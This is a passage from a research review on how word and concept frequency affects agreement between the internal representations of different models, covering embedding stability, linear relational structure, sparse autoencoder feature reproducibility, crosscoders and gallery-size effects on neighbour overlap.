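Researchers were measuring the same kind of overlap years before the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Word embedding methods such as word2vec and GloVe give each word a single list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different lists. Researchers define a word's stability as the overlap between its ten nearest neighbours in different runs. Because the runs differ only by chance, stability is a fairly direct measure of random variation, but it can't measure differences between models from different developers.

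Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on the arts coverage of the *New York Times*. Each pair of runs shared on average four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international". In ten runs on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the rarest words were the least stable and the most common words the most stable. But stability varied greatly among words of medium frequency, and many words that occurred 100 to 200 times were unstable. For GloVe, stability hardly depended on frequency.

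To separate the causes, Wendlandt and colleagues fitted a regression model to the stability of 2,521 words across three embedding methods and seven collections of text. The model explained about 30% of the variation whether or not it included word frequency, and frequency alone explained less than 1%. They concluded that frequency is "not a major factor", though not a negligible one. Part of speech mattered more, as did whether the two embeddings being compared came from the same kind of text. The largest weights were for how early a word first appears in the training text.

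That last factor makes the conclusion weaker than it looks, because frequent words tend to appear early. If a word occurs *n* times at random places, its first occurrence should come about 1/(*n* + 1) of the way through the text. "International" occurs 106 times in the arts coverage, so the formula gives 0.93%, and the actual figure is 1.02%. In a collection of European Parliament proceedings it occurs 669 times, and both figures are 0.15%. Removing frequency from the regression therefore left in much of the same information, through the position of first occurrence. The regression also fitted a straight line to word counts, which would miss a decline concentrated among rare words, and it excluded most rare words by covering only those found in all seven collections.

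Some rare medical terms are as stable as common ones. In *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, Lee and Sun (2019) trained word2vec three times on about 350,000 abstracts and compared the neighbours of 25,491 medical concepts across the runs. "Knee joint operation" occurred 32 times and "anaesthesia procedure" 10,377 times, but both had a stability of 0.8. Most concepts that occurred more than 1,000 times had a stability above 0.5, while those that occurred fewer than 100 times ranged from 0 to 1. Frequency and stability correlated at only about 0.2, although a linear correlation with raw counts probably understates the connection here too.

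The words around a concept were a better predictor of its stability. Concepts that usually appear with the same few words tended to be more stable, even when they were rare. Lee and Sun measured how evenly a concept's occurrences are spread over different context words, using a score called normalised entropy. With four context words, the score would be 1 if each made up a quarter of the total, and 0.42 if one made up 85% and the others 5% each. The correlation between this score and stability was −0.59 when the training text included the non-medical words around each concept and −0.48 when it didn't. Among concepts with fewer than 100 occurrences, the correlations were −0.54 and −0.37, respectively.

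On this evidence, "demurrage" might be fairly stable for its frequency, since it appears mostly among words about ships, cargo and delay. An equally rare word used in more varied contexts would be less stable. Bangachev and colleagues reported one average for each window of 500 words, so their results don't show such differences between equally frequent words.

Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, extended the measurements to many languages and found large numbers of unstable words in most of them. They also cite earlier work by Pierrejean and Tanguy, who found that neighbours varied most for the rarest and the most frequent words, which doesn't fit a steady decline in stability as words become rarer.

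In another test, Burdick and colleagues trained GloVe on samples of English Wikipedia that had between 10% and 60% of their sentences in common. The more sentences the samples shared, the more stable the words were. This supports the argument that shared text keeps models in agreement, although the researchers did not check whether the effect was larger for rare words.

These studies used small collections of text and methods much simpler than today's language models. They make it plausible that rare words have less stable neighbours on average, but that frequency is a poor predictor of how stable any single word's neighbours are.

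### How often a model must see a fact

Two models can agree on a word's neighbours and still differ in how they encode facts about it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations, such as those between a country and its capital or a company and its headquarters. Let *s* be a model's representation of the subject, say "France", in a middle layer, and let *o* be the final representation from which it produces the answer, "Paris". The relation has linear structure if a single matrix W and a single offset b work for nearly every pair:

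o ≈ W × s + b

This would be a surprisingly simple summary of the many layers between *s* and *o*. The researchers estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They then used these estimates to edit the representations of other subjects, for instance to make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. They call the share of edits that changed the answer as intended causality.

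Merullo and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data. They searched about two trillion tokens and counted how often each subject appeared in the same training sequence as its object. The average count for a relation correlated with the relation's causality at 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

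Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average co-occurrence count passed a threshold, whether the model reached it early or late in training. The threshold was about 1,000 for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (an older model with six billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The table applies these thresholds to two invented relations.

| Model | Approximate threshold | Relation with 1,500 co-occurrences on average | Relation with 3,000 on average |
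|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 1,000 | above | above |
| GPT-J | 2,000 | below | above |
| OLMo-1B | 4,000 | below | below |

A relation whose frequency falls between two models' thresholds may be linear in one model and not in the other. This is an inference, since Merullo and colleagues didn't test whether models encode the same relations linearly. Common relations would be above both thresholds and very rare ones below both, so this kind of disagreement would occur in the middle of the frequency range. It could occur even between models trained on the same data, since both OLMo models learned from Dolma.

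Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size, and some relations were linear even below the threshold. The researchers do not claim that frequency causes linear structure, because testing that would have required retraining models on altered data. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42, perhaps because co-occurrence is a poor measure of how often text conveys such knowledge.

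Models can also encode a fact differently and still give the same answer. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, but OLMo-7B, given five examples, named the right constellation 84% of the time. Causality was just 44%, so a model can evidently answer correctly about a rare fact without storing it in this simple form.

Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate how often an object such as "The Beatles" appeared in OLMo's training data, using measurements of linear structure and the probabilities of the model's answers. They then applied the program to GPT-J, which was trained on a different dataset. Its estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used answer probabilities alone. The advantage was smaller when the program was trained on GPT-J and applied to OLMo, at 49% compared with 41%. Frequency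 seems to affect the internals of the two models in similar ways, at least in part.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model's representation of a subject predicts whether a relation is linear, using 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The researchers gave the model only the subject's name followed by "is known for" and measured how strongly its representation of the subject already pointed to the answer before the model was asked for it. This measure correlated at 0.74 with how well a linear formula fitted the relation.

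The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Rohweder and colleagues measured how often the linear formula reproduced the model's own answer. That score can be high simply because many answers begin with the same word. When asked where 91 people had studied, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of them. Merullo and colleagues preferred to measure causality for this reason. Still, the later result suggests that a relation is more likely to be linear if its answers are prominent in what the model has learned about each subject. Co-occurrence counts may measure that prominence only roughly, which is a reason not to treat 1,000 or 4,000 as fixed limits.

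If such a threshold exists and depends on the number of co-occurrences, models trained on more data should reach it for rarer relations. A thousand co-occurrences is one per two billion tokens in OLMo's two trillion training tokens, but one per 36 billion in Qwen3's 36 trillion. Newer models might then differ only on relations much rarer than those on which OLMo and GPT-J differed.

### More data and other languages

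The total amount of training data provides a partial test of the same idea. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared small language models that had each learned a single language. They gave the models translations of the same sentences and measured CKA for 36 pairs of languages. CKA averaged 0.76 for matching sentences and 0.18 when they shuffled the pairing. For individual words matched across the translations, it averaged 0.36, compared with 0.03 after shuffling. The models had no training text in common, so shared passages can't explain their agreement.

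Agreement rose at every step as the training data for each language grew from 5 to 10, 100 and 1,000 megabytes. The last step is the most informative because the models at 100 and 1,000 megabytes were the same size. Ten times as much text gives a model roughly ten times as many examples of a typical word, while the word's share of the text and the room in the network stay about the same. This last rise therefore fits the noise argument better than the arguments from weak training pressure or limited room. But Zhou and colleagues did not sort words by frequency, so the rise in agreement could have come mostly from common words.

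The same study also showed that one model could use another's representations. An English model's representation was rotated to fit a German model, then inserted while the German model was completing a sentence about a capital city. In most cases, the German model switched to the English model's answer. Capitals are among the most common facts in any language, so one would expect such a transfer to work best for them.

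*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the frequency of a fact in the training data strongly predicts whether OLMo recalls it, across and within languages. The relationship appeared early in training and grew stronger. Two models that both recall a common fact will agree on it, but recall rates for a single model can't show whether two models that fail on a rare fact give the same wrong answer.

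Nobody seems to have repeated the word-frequency experiment on models with more than four billion parameters, or in languages other than English. There doesn't seem to be an image version either, though images would make it easier to isolate the effect of frequency, because researchers can choose how many pictures of each class to train on. They could make the same class common for one pair of models and rare for another, so that any change in agreement would come from frequency and not from the kind of thing that happens to be rare.

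## Whether rare internal features recur from one training run to another

Comparisons of words can't cover concepts that have no word of their own, such as a promise that the speaker then takes back. To find these, researchers split a model's representations into features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then check whether the same features recur when they train the SAE again. On average, features that rarely fire recur less often than common ones, but firing frequency poorly predicts whether a particular feature will recur. Almost all of this evidence comes from training SAEs repeatedly on one fixed model, so low recurrence may result from the SAE method rather than from differences in how models represent rare concepts.

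### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the representations of another model, whose own parameters stay fixed. Pythia-160M, for example, is a small open language model that produces 768 numbers for each position in a text. An SAE for it might have 32,768 features. The encoder turns the 768 numbers into 32,768 scores, one per feature. In the common TopK design, the SAE keeps only the *k* highest scores, often 32 or 64, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original 768 numbers by adding up the directions of the active features:

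reconstruction = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F

Here F is the number of features, dᵢ is the direction of feature *i* in the model's internal space, zᵢ is its activation (zero for almost every feature) and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimize the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction over millions or billions of positions. An older design, the ReLU SAE, can keep any number of positive scores, but its loss includes a penalty that grows with their total.

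For the word "demurrage" in a contract, an SAE might approximate the model's activation as the sum of 2.1 times a shipping direction, 1.4 times a direction for charges, and smaller amounts of a few others. The SAE learns its features without concept labels, so researchers work out afterwards what a feature represents from the passages that activate it, usually with the help of a language model.

### How researchers match features

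Features, like neurons, are numbered arbitrarily, so researchers match them by direction. The directions can be compared because both SAEs describe the same model and use the same coordinates. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A common rule counts two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above what chance would produce. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, and the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature would have a similarity of about 0.15.

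Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a feature in another. The algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They ran it twice, once on the features' decoder directions and once on their encoder directions, which determine how strongly an input activates each feature. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

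Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used a simpler rule that matched each feature to the closest decoder direction in the other SAE, even if several features shared the same match. When they compared this rule with one-to-one pairing, the two picked out almost the same features. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares language models with copies that have some weights removed, mainly uses a stricter rule that requires two features to be each other's closest match.

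### Repeated runs on one model

Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same text in the same order, changing only the seed, which fixes the random choices of a training run. On Pythia-160M, 42% of the features in one SAE had a counterpart in the other. On Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of 131,072 features, the figure was 30%. Larger SAEs also overlapped less when the model stayed the same, so this drop doesn't show that larger models have less reproducible features. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

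They also counted how often each feature fired in ten million tokens. The features that fired most often appeared in all nine SAEs, and those that fired least often appeared in only one. The pattern partly reversed between these extremes, where many features found in only one SAE fired more often than features found in all nine, and firing frequency seemed to fall as similarity rose.

Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted quite accurately where it would be active. The algorithm paired it with a feature in the other SAE that was active on short strings inside longer words, often in foreign-language text. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would probably have missed the citation feature, even though both SAEs were trained on the same model.

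### How well frequency predicts recurrence

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a much steadier relationship in *Position*. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with different seeds, paired the features one to one and sorted the pairs by how often they fired.

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs of features | Average similarity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
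| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

Average similarity rises from each band to the next, and Song and colleagues describe the correlation as strong. But similarity varies so much within each band that differences between bands account for only about 6% of the total variation. How often a feature fires is therefore, on its own, a poor predictor of whether it will recur.

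Song and colleagues assigned each pair to a band by the lower of its two features' frequencies, which may also exaggerate the trend. Suppose a feature that fires 5,000 times per million tokens has no real counterpart, and the algorithm pairs it with a leftover feature that fires 10 times. The pair then counts as rare and dissimilar, although one of its features is common. Bad matches would tend to end up in the lower bands even if frequency had no effect on recurrence.

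Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well frequency predicts recurrence. They trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M, called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out the rest. They measured prediction with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature scores higher than a randomly chosen unstable one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Firing frequency alone had an AUROC of 0.61 on Pythia-70M and about 0.49 on GPT-2, a model from a different family.

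A measure called neighbour crowding did far better, scoring 0.82 on Pythia-70M and 0.70 on GPT-2. It is the average similarity between a feature's direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. A classifier that combined crowding, frequency and four other measurements from a single run scored 0.87 on Pythia-70M, and it did just as well without frequency.

Lim and colleagues had expected crowding to make features less likely to recur, since a crowded region seems to leave an SAE more freedom to choose different directions. They checked whether crowded features were being matched to the wrong neighbour. The activations of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90 across the same text, while the next-best candidates had almost no correlation. One explanation they suggest is that crowded regions represent concepts important enough for every run to devote many features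 to them, while isolated features may be accidents of one run. If so, a rare feature with many close relatives, such as one for a type of shipping charge, might recur more reliably than a more common feature with none. Lee and Sun's results for medical concepts likewise depended more on the surrounding words than on the concepts' frequency.

The weak result for frequency doesn't extend to the rarest features, because Lim and colleagues excluded any feature that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million. In the setting used for the main results, this removed only about 3% of the features, but they were the ones most relevant to rare concepts. The two lowest bands in the table above fall below that limit, and they contain the steepest rise in average similarity. Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features were the least shared. Frequency probably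 matters most among the very rarest features and much less among the rest.

Differences in how many rare features an SAE contains might also explain why researchers disagree about whether ReLU or TopK SAEs are more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more reproducible, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, although the ReLU SAEs reconstructed the model's representations less accurately. Song and colleagues found the reverse, with average similarities of 0.82 for TopK and 0.47 for ReLU on Pythia-160M. Their ReLU SAEs had more features that almost never fired, which lowered the average.

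### What the unstable features represent

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared every feature in one SAE with the features in the other 95. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. Stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Even the unstable features fired an average of 1,800 times per million tokens, about 40 times the frequency of the rarest words in Bangachev and colleagues' experiment.

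Most unstable features responded to the surface form of the text. Typical ones fired on words that begin with "Tor" or contain "div", while typical stable ones fired on phrases such as "no longer" or on words about peace and calm. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions a language model wrote for unstable features and 11% of those it wrote for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the descriptions alone 88% of the time. So a feature that seldom fires may represent a fragment of spelling instead of a rare concept.

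Unstable features also mattered less to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some features from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing stable features worsened predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

However, this measures average damage over ordinary text, where specialised terms are scarce. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match terms from knowledge graphs and ontologies, formal lists of concepts and their relations. One or two rare features usually accounted for most of a match, and features active on less than 0.1% of a large text collection contributed 87–94% of the similarity score. The method gives rare features more weight, which raises this share, but it also matched terms better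 than the unweighted version. A feature that is nearly irrelevant to average prediction can therefore still distinguish "demurrage" from other charges.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different SAEs differ individually but occupy much the same part of the model's internal space. For example, one SAE might describe a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The highest similarity between a direction in the first set and one in the second is 0.67, so no feature has a match at the usual threshold, even though both sets span the same region.

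To test for this, Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features and checked how well they described the unstable features of another. These directions worked almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions. The researchers then reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run. This shows that a shared region can produce unstable features, but it doesn't show that a shared region explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

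### Instability in the tool

The runs described so far retrained the SAE but kept the language model's parameters fixed, so any difference between runs has to come from the SAE's training. The 42% figure for Pythia-160M therefore doesn't measure what share of its concepts would recur in a second Pythia-160M trained from scratch. That share could be higher or lower.

How many features recur depends heavily on how much data the SAE is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples from the model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the SAE already reconstructed the model's representations nearly as well as the large-data SAE, but only 2% of its features met a strict matching rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

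A shortage of examples should affect rare features most. If a feature fires once per million tokens, a sample of 5 million tokens gives an SAE 5 examples of it, and a sample of 500 million gives 500. The rarest band in Song and colleagues' table corresponds to between 50 and 1,200 examples over the whole training run. With so few examples, an SAE's rare features can be unreliable even when the language model learned the concept from millions of passages. More data helps only up to a point. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

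Stable features are better evidence about the model than unstable ones because they seem to reflect something it has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters, which had learned nothing, most of the stable features disappeared. A missing match is harder to interpret, because the second SAE may have too little data or may describe the same region with different directions.

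The text used to train an SAE also affects which features it finds. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the assumption that a model builds its representations from a fixed stock of features. Let pᵢ be the share of the SAE's training inputs in which feature *i* is active, and let T(m) be the combined frequency of all features that rank below the *m* most common. Under some conditions on the data and the SAE's settings, they prove that an SAE with room for *m* features recovers feature *i* if

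pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant. A long tail of other rare features makes T(m) larger, so a feature has to be more common to qualify. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the theorem covers only about the square root of *m* features, up to a constant factor, which is about 360 for an SAE with 131,072. The guarantee is probably too cautious, since SAEs recovered far more in Peng and colleagues' simulations.

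They then trained SAEs on two large text-embedding models, using five different selections of text. Between any two selections, 26% to 59% of the features matched, and features that appeared often in both selections were more likely to match. If two laboratories analyse the same model, but one trains its SAE on port regulations and the other on general web text, perhaps only the first SAE will have a feature for demurrage.

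### How common a concept must be to get its own feature

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, measured how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having its own feature. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data, and checked whether each of three SAEs of different sizes had a specific feature for it. In all three, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that actually fire).

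If the same rule holds for other models, it gives a rough idea of which words the SAEs in this section could represent individually. The table assumes that all their features are live, except in the largest SAE, which had about 12 million live features out of 34 million.

| SAE | Live features | Uses per million tokens for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M | 8,192 | about 120 |
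| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | about 60 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | about 30 |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | about 8 |
| *Scaling Monosemanticity*, largest | 12 million | about 0.08 |

"Demurrage" probably occurs fewer than four times per million words. By this rule, none of the SAEs in the seed studies is likely to have a feature for it, so those studies can't show whether such a feature would recur. The extrapolation is rough, because the rule comes from a single model and from concepts with one-word names. The study also couldn't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the SAEs' training text from the effect of its frequency in Sonnet's, because the two texts were so similar.

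A missing feature doesn't mean the model lacks the concept. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. A combination of broader features can also identify a concept. In the study's example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The features for shipping, charges and delay might together identify "demurrage".

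Smaller studies found similar gaps. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE trained on bird photographs had no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own feature, while less common ones share features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialised SAEs to capture the rare concepts of a particular field, which ordinary SAEs represent poorly.

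A larger SAE differs from a smaller one in more than the rarer concepts it adds. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), it may also learn narrower combinations of concepts because they let it describe a text with fewer active features. Peng and colleagues found more continuity, with about 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature SAE recurring in each of five larger ones. Either way, two SAEs should be about the same size before anyone interprets a rare feature missing from one of them as a difference between models.

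### Comparisons between different models

Comparing two language models is harder because their internal coordinates differ. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both. It takes the two models' representations of the same text, encodes them as a single list of feature activations, and reconstructs each model's representation with a separate decoder. Each feature therefore has two decoder vectors, one per model. If the vector for model A is long and the one for model B is close to zero, the feature helps to reconstruct only A, and researchers call it exclusive to A.

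In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) compared two small language models that they had trained separately on the same billion tokens of scientific papers, code and stories. One was dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They used a crosscoder to identify features in the two models, and found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model. The dense model's exclusive features fired less often than the shared ones, as one would expect if models disagree more about rare concepts, but the mixture-of-experts model's exclusive features fired more often.

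These labels are rather loose. Under the formula Chaudhari and colleagues used, a feature counted as exclusive if its direction in one model was less than 60% as long as in the other, so it could still contribute a good deal to both. They also worried that some supposedly shared features pointed in unrelated or opposite directions in the two models, but this is weak evidence against sharing because separately trained models need not use the same coordinates. With only one pair of models, it is unclear whether the difference in firing frequency comes from the design or from chance.

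The method may affect how often exclusive features seem to fire. An exclusive feature lowers the reconstruction error for only one model instead of two, so, other things being equal, it must fire about twice as often as a shared feature to reduce the total error by the same amount. A crosscoder with limited room would therefore tend to find common exclusive features and miss rare ones. This would fit earlier comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned version, in which both models' exclusive features fired more often than shared ones. It would also fit the result for the mixture-of-experts model, though it doesn't explain the result for the dense model.

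Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, tried to correct the bias towards shared features by reserving part of the crosscoder for each model. In a test on artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model but also produced more false alarms. All the versions they tested learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones. In models from the Llama and Qwen families, the new version found a Qwen feature that controlled agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. These features show that models from different developers can differ in ways that affect their answers, but they concern politically charged topics more than rare ones.

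Even a shared feature doesn't establish that both models recognise the concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crosscoder adds the two models' signals together before determining which features are active. When each model's encoder was used alone, the two sets of features generally did not match. A crosscoder feature for demurrage could therefore fire because one model represents the term clearly, even if the other represents only something about ports. The paper also found that a successful translation of one model's representations into another's doesn't guarantee that their individual concepts match.

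*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) comes closer to testing each model separately. It maps the representations of four language models into a shared space, trains a single SAE there and compares which 32 features each model activates for the same input. About 24 of the 32 were the same, an overlap of about 0.6 as a share of all the features that either model activated. The overlap was just as high for pairs that included OLMo, which the SAE had not seen in training. The average doesn't show whether the other eight features were mostly rare, and studies that match features between model families don't seem to break their results down by firing frequency. If two models disagreed on a thousand features that each fire once per million positions, this would affect only about one position in a thousand and barely change the score.

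## What an average agreement score can hide

Suppose researchers compare two models on 1,000 items, of which 950 are common and 50 are rare. Neighbour overlap averages 0.60 on the common items and 0.10 on the rare ones, so the overall score is

(950 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.575

The score would be 0.57 if the models shared no neighbours on the rare items, and 0.60 if they agreed on the rare items as well as on the common ones. Sampling error could easily obscure a difference this small. If the overlap of individual items has a standard deviation of 0.25, the averages of two random samples of 1,000 items will often differ by 0.01.

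The average can even rise while agreement on rare items disappears. If a newer pair of models scores 0.65 on the common items and zero on the rare ones, its average is about 0.62, which looks like an improvement on 0.575.

This arithmetic applies to neighbour overlap, which is a simple mean over items. CKA compares pairs of items and gives more weight to pairs with extreme similarities, so a few unusual items can dominate it. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) studied large image classifiers in which many successive layers had nearly identical representations according to CKA. A small group of images with the same background colour caused this, and the colour differed between training runs. Leaving out the 10% of images with the strongest effect removed the pattern in all three runs examined, and in one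 run leaving out 1% was enough.

Rare items could influence CKA far more than their number suggests, or hardly at all, depending on the length of their representations. Many researchers scale every representation to the same length, which should limit this effect.

### Gallery size and the level of detail

A score also depends on how fine a distinction each item tests. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the image–text comparison behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries, but looked for their neighbours in much larger sets of as many as 15 million items. It mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLlama-3B, a language model.

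With ten neighbours, overlap fell from 0.135 in the original gallery to 0.008 in the largest. With only the single nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but it means the two models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. When *k* grew with the gallery so that it always covered 1% of the items, the overlap held steady.

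This happens because the nearest items in a small gallery may not be very near. The average similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 was 0.80 in the original gallery and 0.91 in a gallery of one million. For captions in OpenLlama, it rose from 0.50 to 0.76. If a gallery contains only one other car, both models will probably choose it as a car's nearest neighbour. In a gallery with thousands of cars, the vision model may choose one photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption that names the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they no longer match. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours, the test mostly measures whether both models group items by broad category, such as cars with other cars.

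To test other explanations, Koepke and colleagues chose the best-matching layers afresh for each gallery size, tried other models, and replaced the captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words. Overlap still fell as the gallery grew, including when they compared language models with video and audio models. In the gallery of one million, stronger language models no longer tended to agree more with vision models when *k* stayed at ten, but the tendency returned when *k* was 1% of the gallery.

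Pairs of models that process the same kind of data were much more stable. In galleries of up to one million items, two sizes of OpenLlama agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of queries, and two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35% to 45%.

Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse in agreement between images and text at least partly to the finer scale of the test. They measured the overlap between sets of ten nearest neighbours, using galleries of 256 to 16,384 images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The table gives their median rates of decline as the change per doubling of gallery size.

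| Models compared | Change in overlap when the gallery doubles |
|---|---|
| A vision model and a language model | −33% |
| Two vision models | −14% |
| Two runs of the same language model with different seeds | −1% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | −50% |

### What larger galleries show about rare concepts

These results concern fine distinctions between images and text. Common things such as cars have the most lookalikes in a large gallery, so many of the lost matches probably involved familiar subjects. Overlap between models of the same modality stayed stable, which also counts against a general collapse. If models agreed only on broad categories, overlap between two language models should have fallen sharply too. The buyer's agent and the shipping firm's agent both run on language models, so the comparison between language models is more relevant to them.

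However, the stable language models were closely related. One study compared two sizes of one model family, and the other compared repeated runs of the same model. Koepke and colleagues provide broader evidence from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They gave captions of the photographs to six language models from different families and measured how similarly the models ranked the distances between captions within a class. The rank correlations were 0.94 to 0.98.

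This seems to conflict with Wu and Khosla's finding that the correlation between language models was near 0.10 among the closest neighbours. Part of the difference may arise because distances among the closest neighbours vary little, which lowers any correlation. The texts also differed, so it is unclear at how fine a scale unrelated language models agree.

If a concept makes up a share *q* of the items, a gallery of *n* items contains about *q* × *n* examples of it, so a small gallery may contain few or no examples of a rare concept.

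| Share of items about the concept | Examples among 1,024 items | Among 1 million | Among 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001 | 1 | 15 |

The same gallery tests rare concepts more coarsely than common ones. An item's ten nearest neighbours can all concern the same concept only if the gallery contains at least ten other examples of it. The original gallery has roughly enough examples of a concept that appears in 1 in 100 items, but a concept that appears in one in a million needs a gallery of more than ten million. In a much smaller gallery, most of the neighbours of a passage about demurrage will be about other subjects. The test can then show whether both models place demurrage near freight charges, but not whether they distinguish one demurrage dispute from another.

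Letting *k* grow with the gallery makes this worse. With 15 million items and *k* set to 1% of them, each neighbour list has 150,000 entries, at most 15 of which concern demurrage. Even if the models disagreed about all 15, that passage's overlap would change by no more than 0.0001.

CKA may also miss rare concepts because it gives the most weight to the directions along which representations vary most. In the ImageNet experiments, when Koepke and colleagues kept only the top three of these directions for each model, the image and text models' distances had a rank correlation of 0.75. With all directions included, the correlation fell to 0.55, but CKA changed by only 0.01 because the top three supplied 80% of its weight. A concept that appears in few items adds little to the overall variation, so disagreement about it would probably lie in directions that barely affect CKA.

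### Correcting for chance

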